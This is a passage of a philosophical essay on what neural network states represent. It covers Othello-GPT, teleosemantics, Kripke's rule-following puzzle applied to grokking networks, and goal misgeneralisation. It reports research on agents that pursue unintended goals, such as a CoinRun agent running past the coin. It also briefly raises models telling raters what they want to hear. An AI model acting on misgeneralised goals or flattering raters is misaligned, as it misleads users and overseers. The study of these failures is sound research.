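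For a language model, the causal chain is longer. Events in Paris lead people to write about it, their text becomes tokens, and the tokens produce activations. A state that is active whenever the text concerns Paris might represent the city, the word "Paris", or that word's tendency to appear with others, such as "France" and "capital".

Asymmetric dependence seems to imply that the state represents the word "Paris" rather than the city. If the word stopped activating the state, and there were no other route to it, the city could no longer affect the state. But if everyone started calling the city something else, the word would still activate the state. So the city's influence on the state depends on the word's, but the word's doesn't depend on the city's.

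"The French capital" and "the city with the Eiffel Tower" may activate the same state in a model, which is evidence that the state doesn't represent either phrase in particular. It may represent the city, since both phrases refer to it. But people also use the phrases in similar contexts, and the model learned from those contexts, so the state could still represent a pattern among words.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tested whether language models track the situation a text describes. The researchers gave models short texts about objects such as a chest and a key, then trained probes to predict facts from the models' activations, such as whether the chest was empty. They found evidence that the activations encode such facts, at least weakly. These facts go beyond which words have appeared, because a text can mention a chest whether or not it is empty.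 But there was no real chest, so the result can't show that a model's states are about particular things outside the text.

### What Othello-GPT learned

These questions are easier to study in a board game, where researchers know everything there is to represent. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used eight-layer networks called Othello-GPT for the experiment described earlier. The networks learned from lists of moves in which each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and nothing indicated which squares were next to each other.

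One network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The first network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the networks had merely memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time in games it could not have seen.

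*Linear* probes, which can only add up the activations with different weights, were wrong about at least 20% of squares on the board. The 1.7% error rate mentioned earlier came from more flexible probes. Those probes were wrong about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so they were not simply computing the board from a record of the moves.

Li and colleagues flipped a square by altering the activations until the probe classified it differently. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included as errors. Over 1,000 positions the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. In another 1,000 cases no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network can't have memorised what to do there, and it averaged 0.06 errors.

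The network's representation of each disc is better described as "current player's or opponent's" than as "black or white", the description Li and colleagues used. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's. These probes were correct for up to 99.6% of squares, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded about 75%. This fits the network's task, which is to predict moves for both players in turn. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the player moving and which belong to the opponent.

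The amount of information doesn't show whether the network represents discs as "mine or yours" or as "black or white", because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. The evidence for "mine or yours" comes from how the network works. Some of its attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "mine" makes a disc count as black when it is black's turn and white when it is white's.

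The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the right moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board. Altering the internal board late in the game still changed its moves, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has more than one way of finding them. Late in a game, for example, nearly every empty square may be a legal move, so a simpler rule could work quite well.

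### Testing for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding took three conditions that many philosophers accept and turned each into a test for language systems. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

A state meets the information condition if a probe can read the property from it in new cases. Othello-GPT easily meets this condition, but so does a version with only one layer, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. Millière and Buckner note that shallow versions don't use the board state to choose moves. By Harding's conditions, these networks have information about the board but don't represent it.

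To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers should remove it, leave everything else alone, and see whether performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is about to choose between "is" and "are". Without the information that the subject is singular, it should no longer reliably choose the right one. If it outputs "was" instead, the researchers have probably damaged something else. In the Othello experiments, researchers replaced the information about a square instead of removing it, and the model's predictions changed to match. The low error rates suggest that the rest of the board representation stayed intact, since damage elsewhere would have caused other wrong moves.

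Harding's test for misrepresentation starts from a system's failures. A model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting that representation alone should make the model accept the sentence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case in a small network, where one part treats two different inputs as the same, which may explain the network's wrong answer.

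The Othello experiments did the reverse, changing the network's representation of the board from correct to incorrect. They show that an incorrect representation would lead to illegal moves, but not that this causes the illegal moves the network makes without intervention. The network trained on championship games would be a good one to test because it makes many more illegal moves. Researchers could find cases where the probe's output for a square is wrong, correct the network's representation of that square, and see whether the network then makes a legal move.

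*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the misrepresentation condition, on the grounds that representing something correctly or incorrectly doesn't by itself explain success or failure. That seems right, since a network could represent the board correctly and still choose a bad move. But we still need the possibility of error to decide what a state represents. Without it, we could just as well say that the horse detector represents "horse or cow at night".

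Harding's tests also don't solve the distance problem, because they apply only to a task the researcher has chosen. Li and colleagues' random games were never played on a physical board, so Othello-GPT's states can at most represent positions in an abstract game, not actual discs. If a language model passed the same tests for "Paris", we would still have to ask whether its task involved the city or only text about it.

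### Features and their labels

Researchers knew to look for a board in Othello-GPT, but they have no such guide to what a large language model represents. They could examine it one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described an image network with a neuron that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The network can use other neurons to tell cats from cars, so it probably doesn't have a concept of "cat or car". More likely, it represents more things than it has neurons, so it spreads each one over many neurons and uses each neuron for several things. If so, the vehicle of each representation is a pattern across neurons.

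Sparse autoencoders are one way to find such patterns, but the features they find depend partly on how many the researchers ask for. Researchers at Anthropic trained three of them on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The one with about a million features had a single feature for San Francisco, the one with four million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. Claude may represent both the city and more specific things about it, or some of the divisions may come only from the method.

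People, or other language models, then label each feature, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. This can hide the disjunction problem. If the strongest examples all involve horses, the label will be "horse", and the cows that activate the feature more weakly will look like errors, even though they might be part of what the feature represents. Nanda and colleagues warn against reading our own preconceptions into a network, as people did when they looked for black and white discs.

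We can sometimes choose between labels for a feature by checking how the rest of the network uses it. If activating the "horse" feature makes a model write about saddles and never about milk, even when a cow activated it, the model is treating the cow as a horse. That makes "horse" a better label than "horse or cow at night". But such tests can't distinguish between two contents that would lead the model to do the same things in every case.

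### Matching the structure of the world

On structural theories, a set of states represents something by sharing its structure, as a map does. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that language models' states for colours and directions are related to one another much as the colours and directions themselves are. Othello-GPT shows a hint of this too. When Li and colleagues plotted the probes' direction vectors for each square, those for neighbouring squares formed a rough grid.

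Structure rules out many candidates, since most things aren't arranged like an Othello board, but it rarely leaves just one. Rotating the board by 180 degrees leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged. A structure that matches the board therefore matches the rotated board equally well, and the match doesn't determine whether a state represents corner A1 or H8. To settle that, we have to know which token activates which state. Structural theories therefore still have to appeal to causes. Similarly, a photograph is of one identical twin rather than the other because she was in front of the camera.

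In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that larger models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, even when some learn from text and others from images. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that agreement between models doesn't show what their states represent. For example, two models that both confused cows at night with horses could agree perfectly. Landau and Keren also cite later research showing that chance similarities become more common as models grow. Correcting for this removed much of the reported agreement, though some similarities of a more local kind remained.

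The evidence from Othello is better, because researchers can compare the models with a known board as well as with one another. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on one network, but it doesn't solve the distance problem, since all seven learned from the same kind of text.

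### When there may be no answer

We may be uncertain what a state represents because nobody has done the right experiment. In 2022, for example, "black or white" seemed a reasonable description of what Othello-GPT's states represented, but later experiments gave good reasons to prefer "mine or yours".

In other cases, there may be no fact about which of two properties a state represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. It is unclear whether the neuron represents the distance or its square, even though Newton's law divides by the square. The two always go together, and whenever the neuron is wrong about one it is wrong about the other. Harding allows that there may be no fact of the matter if researchers can't change the information about one property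 without changing the information about the other.

In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that existing theories based on information or biological function can't pick out contents as precise as those we usually ascribe to mental states.

Some of this imprecision is harmless. The neuron in the gravity example is clearly about the distance between the objects and not their masses, and choosing one description over the other wouldn't change how anyone predicts or explains the network. The imprecision matters more for the horse detector. If there is no fact about whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow at night", there is also no fact about whether it is mistaken when it fires at a cow at night. Many philosophers have therefore looked beyond the detector's causes and effects to determine what it represents, for example to what it learned to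 do.

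## Content from function

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, which is why stopping counts as a failure. Biologists can say this without supposing that anyone intended the heart to pump. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that similarly explain content by the functions that states or their users acquired through selection or learning. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau introduced it in the mid-1980s, according to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*. If the horse detector's signal has the function of indicating horses, it is wrong when a cow sets it off at night, even if cows do so reliably.

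### What gives a thing a function

In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise, so only pumping is their function. But if a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, he goes on gripping it because gripping it lets the current through. Wright's definition therefore implies that the man's grip has the function of conducting electricity. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that Wright later conceded this.

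Karen Neander and others avoid the problem by defining function in terms of selection. Neander defines an organ's function, roughly, as whatever organs of that type did for an animal's ancestors that caused natural selection to favour those organs. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because hearts were selected for pumping. Some philosophers count only recent selection. A penguin's flippers, for example, descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function.

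Functions may also come from learning, as Papineau and Fred Dretske both thought. Justin Garson argued that selection can happen without copying, as long as some things last longer than others because of what they do. Connections in a brain may be an example. If Garson is right, it is much easier for a neural network to have functions, since networks don't reproduce.

### A frog that snaps at pellets

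Frogs flick their tongues at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet thrown past it. Teleosemanticists disagree about whether the frog's visual state misrepresents the pellet, because they identify the state's function differently.

On Millikan's account, a signal's content depends on the systems that use it, which in the frog are those that flick the tongue and digest what it catches. These systems helped the frog's ancestors only when the tongue brought back food, so the signal means roughly "food here now" and is false when a pellet triggers it.

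Neander determines what a representation is about by looking at the system that produces it. A toad's visual system can respond only to how things look, and whether something is nutritious makes no difference to the light that reaches the eye. On Neander's view, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the toad's visual states represent something small, dark and moving. A pellet is all of these, so a toad that eats one has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't nutritious.

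Dretske tied the content of beliefs to learning within an individual's life. A frog that snaps by instinct hasn't learned to do it, so on his view the state that makes it snap isn't a belief about food or about dark specks. But if a wasp stings a frog and the frog then learns to leave striped insects alone, the state that now holds back its tongue came to do so because it indicated insects that sting, so it could represent them.

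Nicholas Shea starts from the task the animal is performing. The animal succeeds when it produces the outcomes that helped to stabilise its behaviour, whether through evolution, through learning from feedback, or by keeping the animal alive. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses this account to identify the frog's task. Frogs kept snapping at dark specks because the specks were flies, or were nutritious, not because they were dark, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed.

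The frog's state could still represent either flies or something nutritious. In 1990 Fodor objected that if all the flies in a frog's world are small dark specks, and all the specks are flies, selection would have favoured the same frogs whether their states represented flies or specks. A teleosemanticist can reply that snapping would have died out if the specks had been grit. But frogs got food by catching flies, and caught flies by snapping at dark specks, and each step helps to explain why frogs still snap. Selection alone doesn't determine which step fixes the content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve this problem and reports a consensus that none is convincing.

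It may not matter that the content of the frog's state is indeterminate, since the frog does only one thing with that state. A person who sees a wax apple can learn that it isn't food and still describe it as round and red, so people must represent how a thing looks separately from whether they can eat it. Language models also use their states in many ways, which could make the content of those states more definite than the frog's.

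### Does gradient descent confer functions?

Developers train networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly applies the rule

w → w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the network's weights, and L is the *loss*, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on some examples. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The weights move a small amount in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η controls how far.

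Suppose there is only one weight and the loss is (w − 3)². If w is 1, the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. With η at 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. The next step is smaller, 0.32 instead of 0.4, and the steps keep shrinking as the weight approaches 3.

Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that this is a form of selection. On his account, selection requires that a system's features vary, that some states last longer than others, and that each state resembles the one before. In a population of organisms, these amount to the usual conditions for natural selection.

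| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutations occur whether or not they would help | Each batch of examples changes the weights in a direction that should lower the loss |
| Retention | Offspring inherit their parents' genes | The new weights are the old ones plus a small change |
| Population | Many organisms, some of which leave more offspring | One network, which changes over time |
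| Why a trait persists | Ancestors that had it left more offspring | Changing it would have raised the loss |

Some philosophers hold that selection requires a population by definition. Arthur replies with the example of a lock that has 23 letter wheels and opens on one particular phrase. Opening it by trying one random combination a second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays in place once it appears, opening the lock takes about ten minutes, even if the letters have to be found in order. The lock ends up with the right letters because they are right, even though there is only one lock and no population.

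The difference in variation is more fundamental. Mutations arise blindly and the environment then selects among them, whereas gradient descent calculates a helpful change before making it. Arthur compares this to selective breeding, but breeders choose which animals mate, not which mutations occur. Still, functions may not require blind variation. If a violinist corrects her grip by following a teacher's precise advice, she holds the bow that way because it improves the sound, just as she would if she had found the grip by trial and error.

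This suggests an argument that correction by consequences is enough. Something has a function if a suitable process put it there, or kept it there, because of what it does. In gradient descent, the errors in a network's outputs determine each correction to its weights, so the weights, and the states they produce, are there because of what they do. The link between what something does and why it is there is in one way tighter than in evolution. As *The New Associationism* (2026) explains, gradient descent scores a network on individual examples, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient for every weight at once, while natural selection affects a gene only through the success of whole organisms.

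Some features of a trained network are by-products with no function, like the noise of the heart. A state that tracks whether the user is writing in French might also carry information about the user's time zone, even if that information never affected the loss. Researchers have an advantage over biologists in telling functions from by-products, because they can save copies of a network throughout training and rerun parts of the process. If blocking a state's effects early in training doesn't increase the loss, the state probably persisted for some reason other than lowering it.

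This account must also explain how new states get their content. No training update favoured a state for representing that a particular user's budget file is in Archive, because the file didn't exist yet. Millikan answers such cases with the example of a chameleon, whose skin has the function of matching whatever the chameleon is sitting on, so a pattern of browns can have the function of matching a branch that none of its ancestors ever saw. Training could similarly favour attention heads that keep track of where things are, and the state they produce for a new file would get its content from that general tracking function.

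### One state through three stages of training

A more serious objection is that the loss in next-token training depends on how well the model predicts text, not on whether the text is true. One test case is a state that is active when a model completes "The capital of Poland is" and makes it write "Warsaw".

During next-token training, the state persisted because "Warsaw" was usually the next word. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków so quietly that most people keep writing "Warsaw". If the model's task is to predict text, "Warsaw" is still a successful answer. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also expresses doubt that this stage could give a model functions that concern things in the world. One exception it discusses is a game, whose rules a model might learn from enough records of play.

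But a system can represent one thing as a means of achieving another. Natural selection favoured accurate vision in frogs only when it helped them leave offspring. A model might likewise work out the real capital first, then adjust its answer if the text seems to come from someone bad at geography. Williams suggests testing this by altering the activations so that they correspond more closely either to the real capitals or to the places people mention together most often. These probably differ for Australia, since people write about Sydney so much. If the change towards the real capitals improved the model's predictions more, that would be evidence that the model relies on the facts.

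In 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this. They pushed activations away from the values that matched a city's latitude and longitude, and the models got much worse at naming the country it was in. Williams points out that they measured whether the answers were true, although these models had learned only to predict text. They also didn't compare this effect with the effect of disturbing the patterns among words.

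Next, developers train the model on human feedback. People mark down false answers because they are false, so the state now persists partly because Warsaw is the capital. Williams concludes that such models can have the task of giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" would be a mistake after the move to Kraków. But raters can only reward answers they believe, so if they hadn't heard about the move, they would keep approving "Warsaw". As with the frog, the state's function is unclear. It could be to help produce true answers or to help produce answers that raters accept. The difference matters more here because people want to know whether a model is telling them the truth or what they would like to hear.

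Reinforcement learning on tasks can work without human raters. Suppose an agent has to send documents to Poland's ministries and earns a reward only if they arrive. The reward then depends on where the ministries are, whatever anyone believes. But if a program compares the address with a stored list instead, the reward depends on the list. So to tell what function this stage of training confers, we have to know what the reward depended on, not just that the training used tasks.

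The state may also keep its old function. If none of the later training involved Poland, the state is there only because it helped to predict text. If the training did involve Poland, any change to the state that led to wrong answers would have lowered the reward, and later updates would have tended to reverse that change. The state would then persist for a new reason. A teleosemanticist who counts recent selection would have to say that its content could shift from what people write about Warsaw to the city itself, even if the weights behind it had hardly changed.

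### A bank's loan program

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever describe a similar shift. A bank trains a program to predict which borrowers will default. It then retrains the program using how much money each decision cost, and the program begins to approve some small loans that borrowers don't repay. If its "yes" still means that the borrower won't default, the program now makes more mistakes. But Cappelen and Dever suggest that "yes" has come to mean that there won't be a *costly* default, in which case approving a £500 loan that goes unpaid may not be a mistake.

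In the last version, the program learns from the bank's overall financial health. Cappelen and Dever resist the natural conclusion that it now detects loans that are good for the bank. If the bank hired a human adviser and asked what he looked for in an application, "loans that are good for the bank" would be an evasive answer. He must look for some other property, and the bank's health is only his reason for looking for it.

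This distinction supports Neander's view of the frog, since food could be the reason the frog detects dark specks without being what it detects. But it also undermines the verdict on the second version, because avoiding costly defaults might likewise be only the reason that program looks for some unknown property. To know what either program detects, we would have to examine how it decides as well as what its training rewarded.

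Cappelen and Dever's broader proposal is to take theories of content that philosophers developed for people, remove whatever is specific to people, and apply the rest to AI. Function plays a limited part in this. They use it to explain *predication*, which is applying a property to something, as when a credit-scoring program classifies an applicant called Lucie as high risk. They suggest that an internal event counts as predication if its function is to produce judgements that guide action.

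They list three possible sources of that function: the designers' intentions, whatever promotes the system's own survival, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. They don't pick one, but suggest favouring whichever gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge. That seems a sensible way to choose a useful description, but if it is meant to explain what gives the program its content, it makes that content depend partly on interpreters, which most teleosemanticists want to avoid. The training history is another source, and it could settle some cases regardless of what would be useful to anyone.

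### Swampman and the lucky network

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like the original, but none of his states has a history of selection or learning. According to the standard versions of teleosemantics, he has no beliefs when he first appears.

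Suppose a program sets a network's weights at random, and they happen to match a trained model's. The random network also answers "Warsaw", and every probe or intervention gives the same results on both networks. But the random network's states have no functions, so they have no content.

A copy of a trained model's weights inherits the functions of the original, unlike an identical file that arose by chance. If training had produced other weights, the copy would have had those instead, much as a child's genes depend on its parents'. This matters because companies run many copies of each model, and hardly any of those copies went through training.

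According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he would acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. The lucky network couldn't learn this way in ordinary use, because its weights would stay fixed. However, Shea also counts contributions to a system's own persistence as a source of functions. If a company kept running the network because its answers were right, and would otherwise have deleted it, its states could begin to acquire functions. Similarly, someone who generated vast numbers of random networks and kept the only one that answered well would already have selected it.

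The remaining case is a network that answers well by luck and that nobody has tested or kept for its answers. The trained model's history explains why its success isn't luck. But once the lucky network exists, we can explain its answers to a thousand new questions about Poland in the same way as the trained model's. If content is supposed to explain behaviour, it is hard to see why only the trained model should have it. A teleosemanticist can reply that only the trained model can make mistakes, because only its states have functions. If both networks output "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the lucky one has produced a false sentence without failing at any task. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already think that a state's standard of correctness has to come from its history.

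### Does teleosemantics assume what it should explain?

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) objects that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation, but argues that a state qualifies for teleosemantic treatment only if the rest of the system already uses it to guide behaviour in the right way. If this means using it *as a representation*, the theory assumes what it should explain. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication.

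The right kind of use doesn't seem to have to involve content from the start, so the charge seems to fail. Suppose a mutation connects a light-sensitive cell to an animal's tail, so that shadows make it swim away. At first, the shadows merely cause the movement. If shadows often come from predators, animals with the connection survive more often, and after many generations the cell's signal has the function of helping them escape. Similarly, a network's random initial weights pass numbers from layer to layer before any state has a function. Training then preserves and strengthens some of these connections because of their effects. Nothing in either case needs to use a representation before one exists.

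Wu objects that such accounts describe physical states without explaining why any of them count as representations. A teleosemanticist can answer that representing something just is having the right sort of function, so there is nothing further to explain. But they then have to say which functions are of the right sort. The heart's pacemaker cells send a signal that other cells use to time their contractions, and evolution favoured the signal for that effect, yet few people would say that it represents anything. One possible requirement is that the same state should guide different actions depending on the system's other states. A dog's information about the cat meets this requirement, but the pacemaker's signal does not.

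## Which rule or goal has a network learned?

On a teleosemantic view, a network's states get their functions from the outputs that training rewarded. But training uses a limited number of examples, and many rules fit any limited set. A network that gets every sum right in training might be adding, or it might be following another rule that gives the same answers on those sums and different ones elsewhere. Such cases raise two philosophical puzzles that are easy to confuse.

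### Quus and grue

Saul Kripke set out one of the puzzles in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

In that case, she should have answered 5. Everything Jones has ever calculated fits quus as well as addition. She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. But she has only ever counted small heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic claims that no fact about Jones's past behaviour or her mind, however well she remembers it,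 makes it true that she meant addition.

The other puzzle is Nelson Goodman's, from 1955. Something is *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. According to *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), the data therefore support "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. But only the first leads us to expect that emeralds first observed after that date will be green.

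Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports, and people could eventually check the prediction by digging up more emeralds. Kripke's puzzle is about what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another, and more observations may not help. If Jones did answer 5, she might have followed quus correctly or made a mistake in addition.

### A network that adds on a circle

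In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 68 + 57 should give 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network soon memorised these examples but did badly on the other pairs. At that stage it was computing something like quus, a function that matches addition on the training examples but differs elsewhere. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

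By studying the weights and activations, the researchers worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle, as if the numbers lay around a clock face, and combines the angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

All five cosines reach their maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, so that answer scores 5. One value of k wouldn't be enough, because with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But with k = 35 the same answer scores −0.99, and its total over all five values is only about 1.4. The network did much worse when the researchers removed any of the five components from its output, and slightly better when they removed everything else.

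The training examples didn't change, so they can't explain why the network switched from memorising to adding. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to *weight decay*, a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights. Adding by angles needs smaller weights than memorising does, and networks trained without weight decay or something similar never made the switch.

For networks, the biases of the training process are part of the answer to Goodman's puzzle. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that such networks favour simple functions, though this is probably one of many biases. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses Goodman's objection to appeals to simplicity. People who used the word "grue", and "bleen" for the reverse, would have to define "green" as "grue before the date and bleen afterwards",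 and would think "All emeralds are green" was the more complicated claim.

What is simple for a network doesn't depend on an observer's language in this way, because weight decay acts on the network's actual weights. But it may differ from what is simple for us. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the possibility that networks generalise from features that people can't recognise. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), finding a simplicity bias only begins to explain why networks generalise well, because every learning method has to make restrictive assumptions.

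### Is the network really adding?

Kripke's sceptic would still ask what makes it a fact that the final network follows the rule for addition. A dispositionalist would answer that the network is disposed to give the right sums. Kripke objected that people's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so her dispositions fit both addition and a function that differs from it only for those numbers.

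Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break even on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian pointed out that the glass could be physically the same there as it is here, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add numbers that large. This difficulty doesn't arise for the small network, because it accepts only 12,769 inputs and researchers can try them all.

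Language models accept much longer numbers, so the difficulty returns. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) found that models added numbers almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research didn't eliminate the collapse, although many postponed it. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule should get worse gradually, as limits on memory and precision began to matter. The sudden collapse suggests that these models learned something tied to the lengths they had seen. But a sceptic could equally describe them as adding correctly up to a sharp limit on their capacity.

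Mistakes are a further problem for the dispositional answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions determine her rule, she is following an odd rule perfectly. Jared Warren suggested counting only the answers people would give in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and sober. Critics reply that a clear-headed person could still consistently give wrong answers for the function she means.

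Knowing a network's mechanism isn't enough to identify its mistakes. Suppose a fault in the small network's weights makes it answer 5 to 68 + 57, while it still gets every other sum right. We would naturally say that the network is adding and has made one mistake, but the altered weights are a mechanism too, and they compute a function that gives 5 for that sum. Kripke argued that to say any machine has broken down, we need to know how it was supposed to work, and we can't learn that from its physical state alone.

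Suppose that someone trained another network to give 5 for 68 + 57, perhaps as a secret signal, and ended up with exactly the same weights. Its answer of 5 would not be a mistake. A teleosemanticist can explain the difference by the networks' histories. But if the first network's training examples did not include 68 + 57, its training rewarded addition no more than it rewarded "addition, except that 68 + 57 gives 5".

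Lewis's reply to Kripke may help here. He thought that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big. Following quus means doing something different, and he thought that nothing about Jones amounts to an intention to do that. On his view, addition is therefore more natural and the better candidate for what she means. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that Jones knows what she means without working out which function is most natural.

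Researchers can check part of what Lewis said in a network. A network that computed quus would need some way to detect numbers of 57 or more and switch to answering 5. Nanda and colleagues found nothing like this. The same five components account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs, including those it never saw in training. That is a good reason to say that the network adds, and that a fault which changed one answer would be interfering with its adding. A sceptic can still ask why using one method throughout counts as "going on in the same way", but the same doubt could be raised about hearts and thermostats, so it gives no special reason to deny that a network follows a rule.

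A mechanism can also fit several descriptions. Researchers had distinguished two kinds of network, "clocks", which add the two angles, and "pizzas", which average the two points on the circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the only one that appears in every set. Similarly, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. These descriptions differ on how the networks add, but they all imply that the networks do add.

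Kripke's answer was that we can say Jones means addition if her answers agree with the community's often enough and aren't bizarre when they are wrong. Barman and colleagues note that this suits people better than models, because people keep correcting one another, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. Community standards don't tell us which rule the network learned. They explain why 5 is the wrong answer for anyone who wants to know the sum, but 5 would be just as wrong for that person if someone had trained the network to give it.

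### The agent that ran past the coin

Training can be consistent with more than one goal, just as it can with more than one rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was worth 10 points and was the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

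In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent in a new setting keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Success rates alone can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way didn't seek out the moved coin and ran right past it when it missed. It still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%.

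Several goals fit the agent's training perfectly, and later tests ruled out some of them:

| Possible goal | When the coin was elsewhere | When the agent could pass through the end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Ruled out, because it usually ran past | Already ruled out |
| Reach the end wall | Fits | Ruled out, because it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there |
| Go as far right as possible | Fits | Fits |
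| Get as far as possible from the start | Fits | Fits |

The last two goals remain possible because the agent always started on the left. Starting it on the right would distinguish between them, but other goals could fit that result too.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if it separates the intended goal from a substitute. Including a few of these levels in training can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. Its training was also consistent with the goal "get the coin if it is in the rightmost fifth", but the agent generalised as people would.

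Moving right might be a habit rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment is better evidence of a goal. They trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way through new mazes to that corner. A habit of going up and right would often have led it into a dead end.

### Unknown goals, several goals and no definite goal

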